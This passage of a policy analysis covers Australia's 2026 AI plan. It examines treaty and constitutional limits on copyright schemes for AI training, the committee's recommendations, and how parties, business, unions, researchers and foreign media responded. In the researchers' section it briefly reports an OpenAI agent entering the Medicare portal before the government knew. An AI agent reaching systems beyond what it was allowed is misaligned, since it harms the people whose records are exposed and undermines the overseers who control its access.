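Both letters say the proposals would breach Australia's treaties. The main test comes from Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty dating from 1886, which gained this test in 1967. A country can allow people to copy works without the author's permission only if the exception meets three conditions:

1. It applies "in certain special cases".
2. It does not conflict with "a normal exploitation of the work".
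3. It does not "unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author".

An exception has to pass all three steps. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement extends a similar test to the other exclusive rights in copyright, and Australia's free trade agreement with the United States contains one too.

The best guide to what the words mean is a WTO case that the United States lost in 2000. American law let many bars, restaurants and shops play music from the radio without paying songwriters. The WTO panel said that a special case had to be clearly defined and narrow, and it found this exemption too broad because most American restaurants and bars were small enough to qualify. The panel also found that free use conflicted with normal exploitation because songwriters ordinarily charge for such use. The United States paid compensation for three years but did not change the law.

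An exception for AI training would be clearly defined, but it might not be narrow if it covered every published work and every commercial developer. The second step depends largely on the dispute about markets. If authors normally sell training licences, or plausibly could, a law that lets companies avoid buying them conflicts with a normal way of earning money. There is less conflict if such licences really are unworkable. A government defending a compulsory scheme under the treaties would therefore want to show that the market has failed, which gives rights holders an extra reason to sign deals, as evidence that the market works.

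Payment matters mainly at the third step. The 1967 conference gave the example of companies that photocopy a fairly large number of articles for their own use. This might not harm authors unreasonably if the law required the companies to pay fairly. But the conference also said that copying which conflicts with normal exploitation is prohibited, so a scheme that fails the second step is not allowed even if it pays authors well.

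Voluntary licences raise no problem under the three-step test because the author agrees to them. Supporters of extended collective licences say these are a way of managing rights, not an exception to them, and that argument is persuasive if opting out is easy. There is a reasonable argument that a statutory licence with a proper fee passes the third step, but whether it passes the second is disputed. The option based on a set number of deals is the weakest because most owners would get nothing.

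A fund could also conflict with national treatment, the treaty rule that generally requires Australia to treat foreign authors as well as its own. The Digital Creators Coalition argued that a fund for Australians alone would break this rule in Australia's trade agreement with the United States. If the fund also covered foreign authors, they would probably receive most of the money, and the Hobart novelist's payment would be much closer to $105 than to $7,000.

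The Berne Convention also forbids countries from making foreign authors complete formalities, such as registration, before they can enjoy or exercise their rights. A duty to "digitally protect" a novel closely resembles a formality. The government could answer that the novelist has copyright with or without digital protection, which only determines whether an exception applies. The European Union's opt-out for commercial data mining depends on a similar distinction.

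News/Media Alliance called the rumoured schemes a "clear violation" of the treaties. That is too strong, since nobody has published a bill, and Japan and Singapore have allowed commercial data analysis for years without losing a WTO case over it. This does not prove that their laws comply, because only governments can bring WTO cases.

She might have a better argument under the Constitution, which says the Commonwealth can acquire property only on just terms. Sims warned of a constitutional challenge. In 2012 the High Court rejected such a challenge by record companies to a cap on what radio stations pay them, but that cap had been in the Copyright Act from the beginning. A new law would take away authors' existing power to refuse, so the government could not rely entirely on that case. It could still argue that a fee set by a tribunal amounts to just terms. A law that let a company use her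 novels without paying her would be harder to defend.

The fund would need careful drafting too. In 1989 Parliament allowed people to tape music at home and made sellers of blank tapes pay into a fund for copyright owners. The High Court struck the scheme down in 1993 because the payment was a tax, and the Constitution requires taxes to be in a separate law. Parliament could avoid that problem by putting the payments in a separate bill, or perhaps by requiring them only from companies that want the safe harbour.

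### The position in early December

The parliamentary committee's chair, Labor's Jo Briskey, and deputy chair, Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam, had written to Albanese on 13 October with the committee's early view. They asked for a copyright review to address the barriers to training AI in Australia while keeping creators in control of their work and paid for it (Bledsoe (2026), in *WTF now?! #56*).

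The committee's final report of 24 November kept both aims. Recommendation 31 asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. The committee also wanted companies to disclose their training data. But Bansal (2026) pointed out in *AI is learning from creators’ work* that the committee did not explain how the payments would work. All five schemes could arguably meet a goal this general, so the recommendation does little to narrow the choice.

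APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomed the finding that creators must keep control. But Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that the music industry still opposed any change to the law. If the opposition does support a change, its position has shifted since September, when Cash wanted the government to enforce the existing law and make AI companies negotiate. With that support, Labor could pass a bill without the Greens or Pocock.

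Creators may also sue. On 20 November Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal saw a conflict with the committee's approach, because a payment scheme would allow training for a price, while creators in the class action would argue that training should not have happened without their consent. The two could coexist if the scheme covered only future training, but they would conflict if the companies asked for a release from past claims as part of the deal. Such a request seems likely, given Anthropic's wish for certainty about what it owes.

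The government was still consulting in early December and had not chosen a scheme. It expects to have draft legislation in early 2027. As Bansal describes it, Recommendation 31 covers only companies that train large language models in Australia. Read literally, that would exclude companies that train music or image generators there. Australian writers would also receive nothing from a developer that trained its language model overseas.

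## How parties, business, researchers and other countries responded

Creators and AI companies argued mainly about copyright. Most of the other groups judged the plan as a whole, and few rejected it outright. Their views could affect the final law, because Labor needs the support of the opposition or the Greens to get a bill through the Senate.

### The opposition, the Greens and the independents

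On 19 July Andrew Bragg, the opposition's housing spokesman, said the opposition would not block laws on data centres' power and water use. According to Michael West Media's *Energy red tape could ‘stall AI data centre boom’* (2026), he called the idea "a nice concept" but feared that more red tape, on top of Labor's "punitive" taxes, would scare off innovation. He said an approval would take eight years, as it does for a gas or renewable energy project, if the government put the rules into federal environmental law.

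Albanese had proposed a separate framework, though the existing law is not slow for every project. The Western Downs data centre got federal clearance in 58 days, but a project that needed a full assessment would take much longer.

Charlton replied that Australia had to decide whether to own AI or rent it from abroad, and that tough standards would help data centres keep their "social licence" (public acceptance). He also saw value in storing Australians' photos and medical records in the country. He is right about storage, but Australians would still be renting AI if an American company ran its own model in Queensland.

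Aaron Violi, an opposition frontbencher, asked whether the bill was about AI at all. Rintoul, in *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*, reported Violi's complaint that Albanese and Ayres had conflated building data centres with the use of AI across the community. His question was fair in July, when Ayres had described only rules for large data centres.

The Greens welcomed the planned rules but wanted data centre construction to stop until the rules took effect. Sarah Hanson-Young, who chairs the Senate inquiry into data centres, said in the Australian Greens' *Greens call for Moratorium on Data Centre building* (2026) that more than 90 centres were already in the pipeline. Albanese had said in his speech that Australia could not pause AI, but the Greens were making a much smaller request, to pause new hyperscale buildings. The government could get some of the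 benefit of a moratorium by announcing a cut-off date now and applying the later law to every project approved after that date. Australian governments often do this with tax changes to stop people from rushing to beat the new rules.

Shoebridge also objected to giving American AI companies government data, saying this raised questions of consent, privacy and surveillance. Rintoul's examples are official travel advice and emergency information, which are public and contain little about individuals. Shoebridge's objection would be much stronger if the government later included personal records. He had also called for an independent regulator, and in November, after the Medicare incident, the government met at least part of that demand by proposing an AI safety regulator (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*).

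Two conservative governments, Queensland and the Northern Territory, did more than the federal opposition to change the plan. In July the other governments went ahead despite the two governments' objections to the renewable power rule, and agreed to treat data centres as "market participants" in the national electricity market, according to Argus Media's *Australian data centre green push on despite opposition* (2026). After Albanese made a concession to the two governments in August, Hanson-Young said in the Australian Greens' *PM’s data centre backflip is a climate and energy disaster* (2026) that he had given in to the fossil fuel industry and big tech "at the first hurdle".

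The independents focused on particular laws. Pocock opposed the copyright proposals, and Chaney worked on legislation on children's chatbots. Pauline Hanson, leader of the right-wing party One Nation, also called for enforceable AI measures in a press club speech, according to UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union. She may not have been responding to the July plan.

### What Ed Husic called "doomed to failure"

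On the morning of the speech, the headline of SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) attributed the "doomed to failure" warning to someone "inside Labor". That person was Husic, the former industry minister, and readers could easily take the headline to mean that he expected the new plan to fail.

Husic had told Sky News the day before that giving big technology companies a social licence was "sadly doomed to failure", according to an AAP story published by Michael West Media. He said self-regulation had not worked and no company would adopt limits alone. He did not say that the Office of AI or the power rules would fail. As a minister he had wanted an enforceable AI Act, so his complaint was that Labor might regulate too little.

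The data centre rules partly address his point, since they would bind every large new centre and no owner would have to act before its competitors. But the government offered nothing similar for AI models in July, and did so only in November, with the duties for frontier companies.

Albanese gave the speech just before Labor's national conference, when the party was divided over how strictly to regulate AI. Charlton told Middleton that regulation and opportunity were "fused", because Australia would get the benefits of AI only if the government could guarantee safety and public confidence. The state paused the Western Downs project amid local opposition, which supports this claim. But the claim is probably too strong, because a company can still build a data centre in a district that distrusts it if the government approves.

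### Business: certainty against cost

Bran Black of the Business Council of Australia welcomed the Office of AI but not the mandatory rules. In *Doorstop at the University of Sydney*, he proposed that governments give priority to projects that bring new power generation or use little water, without requiring either. The March Expectations already work roughly this way, and a developer who needs no federal approval can ignore them. Priority does not rule out any project, and it becomes less valuable as more developers qualify.

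As a warning, Black mentioned that AirTrunk, a data centre company founded in Sydney, had just committed $42 billion to India. This is weak evidence against the Australian rules, which did not exist yet. India also has about 50 times as many people as Australia, so AirTrunk had other reasons to invest there. A company moving a project out of Australia because of the rules would be much better evidence.

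AirTrunk wants Australia to treat data centres as "anchor tenants" for clean energy, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia should treat data centres as ‘anchor tenants’ for clean energy infrastructure*. An anchor tenant is a big, reliable customer, like a supermarket whose long lease makes a bank willing to finance a shopping centre. A data centre can similarly help a wind farm get financed by agreeing to buy its power, so AirTrunk's position is closer to the government's than Black's example suggests. AirTrunk and the government could still disagree about whether the law should require this, and about how much of a wind farm's output each data centre has to buy.

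John Oh, a Commonwealth Bank analyst, told clients that the main risk was data centres needing electricity before the new power generation was ready, Michael West Media reported. This problem could affect even companies that are willing to cooperate.

The industry association, Data Centres Australia, had called the March Expectations "strange". Its chief executive told Capital Brief (*The ‘invisible problem’ industry sees in Labor’s green data centre plan*) that they ignored the energy used by servers in ordinary offices. The September thresholds still leave these servers out. A company with 1 MW of old servers in its basement would have no federal duties, but if it moved them to an efficient 60 MW co-location centre, the centre's owner would have to meet the energy rules and could pass on the cost. The rule could therefore slightly discourage a move that saves electricity.

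The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry wanted certainty. Its chief executive, Andrew McKellar, said in the chamber's *AI opportunity significant, but detail will be critical* (2026) that the government had already tried several approaches to AI and he hoped "the goalposts won't be shifted again". The government changed its approach again less than four months later, when it added the frontier duties.

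Business groups tended to ask for both certainty and low costs, which are different goals. A developer might prefer a strict law passed in March 2027 to a mild one that ministers kept rewriting until 2029. Black suggested that Parliament might first pass only a framework and add the standards later. That would make it easier for the government to meet its deadline, but developers would still not know what they had to build.

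Technology companies were mostly positive. Jane Livesey of Microsoft strongly supported the plan's ambition and thought central coordination would help businesses decide faster, according to *Industry cautiously supportive of govt's new Office of AI* (Pollock, 2026). Several others thought the government should do more in areas where they sell products or services, which may be right but would also benefit them. UiPath, whose software manages AI agents, said the harder question was how to govern agents at work. The Australian Computer Society, which certifies IT professionals, wanted more money for skills and professional development. Paul Butterworth of the software company IFS, however, could not see how the announcement would meaningfully change the way businesses used AI.

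*Industry welcomes Australia's new National Office of AI* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering was worried about funding. The academy put global spending on AI at nearly $3 trillion this year, while Australia had committed just over $300 million in five years. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the Australian figure must leave out most private investment. Amazon alone plans to spend $20 billion on data centres in the country. But public funding of about $60 million a year is still small if the government wants Australians to develop AI as well as host it.

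The largest economic estimates are for gains from using AI and have little to do with data centres. Black cited a possible 4% increase in GDP, or about $100 billion, and Anthropic told a Senate inquiry that widespread use of AI could raise labour productivity growth by up to 1.2 percentage points. An accounting firm in Perth can use a model that runs in Oregon, so these estimates are a reason to help businesses adopt AI but only a weak reason to relax the rules on data centres' water and power use.

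### Unions and the dispute over jobs

In April the ACTU (the national union federation) and the Australian Services Union had demanded immediate rules on AI at work "before the horse has bolted", according to The Australian Financial Review's *ACTU, ASU Call on Employment Minister Amanda Rishworth to Put AI Safeguards* (2026). They also disputed official findings about the risk to jobs.

In July the federation welcomed a plan that contained no such rules. ACTU's *Unions welcome PM's AI intervention* (2026) describes the standards as a way to monitor the effects of AI, create secure jobs and build "sovereign AI capability". The proposed training duty could help an apprentice electrician at a large data centre, but it would not help a payroll clerk whose employer replaces half the team with software.

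Black said that AI had so far created more jobs than it had removed, and that the government's figures showed employment rising in every sector. Fan Yang, a researcher at Melbourne Law School, told Scimex that such figures give little information about the quality of the jobs. She expected AI to follow the pattern of gig work, which Australia was slow to regulate, and bring longer hours, less security and more surveillance by software.

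Both could be right, since a hospital might hire more staff and also start timing their tasks with AI. Total employment figures also do not show what would have happened without AI, so rising numbers are weaker evidence for Black's view than they seem.

### Researchers: late, vague or about right

The University of Sydney and the Scimex science media service collected expert reactions to the speech. Most welcomed the Office, although several also asked for more research funding, which would benefit their own universities.

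Vitomir Kovanović of Adelaide University told Scimex that the plan came about three years late, and pointed to the EU's AI Act. Other experts wanted to wait on copyright. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, said Australia could not settle the question alone while major lawsuits continued overseas. King, of the Productivity Commission, also advised learning from other countries first. Waiting does little harm for a rule that Australia can change later, but more for data centres, which will stand for 30 years.

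Researchers also disagreed about whether existing law was adequate. Brendan Walker-Munro, a law lecturer at Southern Cross University, told Scimex that using AI to develop a biological weapon might not be illegal. He compared it to leaving all the parts of a machine gun unassembled on a coffee table. Australia has banned the development of biological weapons since 1976, so any gap is probably at the design stage. King thought it "naïve" to try to cover every harm from AI in a single set of laws. The two views are compatible, because Parliament could close this gap by amending the weapons law.

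Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher, told the University of Sydney that a country only now preparing for ordinary generative AI was "nowhere near ready" for agents that can plan, use tools and act over time. An OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal four weeks earlier, but the Australian government did not yet know.

Her colleague Velloso doubted one of the usual remedies, human oversight of AI decisions, because it "does not scale". If software makes 10,000 decisions a day, checking each one for five minutes would take more than 100 full-time staff. The Lowy Institute added that an organisation could make decisions faster while losing the ability to understand them, so measures of productivity should also count lost knowledge and resilience.

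Sustainability researchers supported rules for data centres. Deanna D'Alessandro, who directs the Net Zero Institute, wanted the framework to be based on independent evidence. Jun Huang, a chemical engineer, argued that renewable power needed backup from fossil fuel plants, and that investment in data centres could pay for capturing those plants' carbon. The Greens would reject this argument. The carbon capture proposal is also speculative, since very few power stations anywhere capture their carbon.

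### What the public thinks

Middleton wrote that Australians use AI widely, but that research consistently finds most do not trust it. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025. Among the Australians, 36% were willing to trust AI and 77% thought it needed regulation.

That survey long predates the July plan and covered regulation in general. Someone who wants strict rules for chatbots may have no opinion about who pays for a power line. The figures help explain why no major party called for AI to go unregulated, but they do not show support for the specific rules Albanese chose.

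### Coverage abroad and the risk of a trade dispute

Foreign news organisations emphasised different parts of the plan. *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in the South African newspaper The Citizen, presented it as a coordinated response to the opportunities and challenges of AI. Manfredi (2026), writing for an American entertainment audience in *Australia vs. AI*, presented it as a fight over copyright theft.

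China's state-run Global Times reported Taylor's criticism that the Office only added positions. In November, the state news agency Xinhua listed the new duties for frontier companies. Neither report is a statement of China's diplomatic position.

Rintoul reported that Japan's minister for AI strategy would visit Australia in August, which suggests interest but not approval. Britain reorganised its AI policy in July, probably too soon after Albanese's speech to have been copying Australia. Parliament has also not yet passed a law for other governments to copy.

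The United States could cause the most trouble, because most of the affected companies are American. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. Australia's power and water rules would apply equally to local and foreign owners. That makes it difficult to claim that they discriminate, but Trump did not limit his threat to treaty breaches.

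Some of the other conditions are riskier. Australia's free trade agreement with the United States generally bans governments from making investors buy local goods or hand over technology. If the bill turned the March request to buy from Australian suppliers into a legal duty, the American government might have grounds for a complaint. A duty to train apprentices would be safer. The agreement does not let companies sue Australia directly, so they would have to persuade the American government to act.

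American businesses would lobby Washington on both sides of the copyright issue. AI companies want easier access to Australian works, while the Digital Creators Coalition wants strong copyright protection to be a priority in "economic diplomacy", so one American industry will probably complain whatever scheme Australia chooses.

The plan also depends on American policy, because a data centre in Queensland would not help much if the US government stopped the company from running its best model there. King noted that the US government had recently moved to limit access to frontier models, and suggested that Australia work with other "middle powers" to secure its supply.

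### Does the plan deter investment or court it?

Black and Bragg feared that the plan would drive investors away. Shoebridge called it a "red carpet" for Meta, Palantir and Amazon, and Raffaele Fabio Ciriello of the University of Sydney Business School said the government still treated AI mainly as a matter of attracting investment. These views conflict on the plan's overall effect, but each reflects part of it. The power rules add costs, while faster approvals and the aim of unlocking AI training are meant to attract companies.

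Evidence could settle some of these disputes:

| Claim | Who makes it | What would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules will drive projects overseas | Black and Bragg | Final investment decisions in Australia and similar countries, and the reasons companies give for moving |
| Data centres will open before their power supply | Oh | The opening dates of each centre and the plants it backs |
| AI creates more jobs than it removes | Black; unions dispute the official findings | Hiring, pay and hours at similar firms with and without AI |
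| Australia carries the costs while foreign owners take the profits | Ciriello | Power bills, tax, wages and local research spending linked to each centre |

Investment figures will be easy to misread. If developers hurry to get approval before the rules begin, investment will look strong in 2026 and weak in 2028, even if the ten-year total is unchanged. Announcements are also poor evidence, because many announced data centres never open. Construction spending would be better evidence, but it will take several years to show a trend.

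Ciriello wants public and community ownership of AI infrastructure, so his main objection does not depend on how much companies invest. He compares the present approach to the gas industry, in which foreign companies exported much of the value. If the plan attracted the whole $155 billion that Westpac estimates is in the data centre pipeline, Black would probably call it a success, but Ciriello could still object that Australians did not control the infrastructure.
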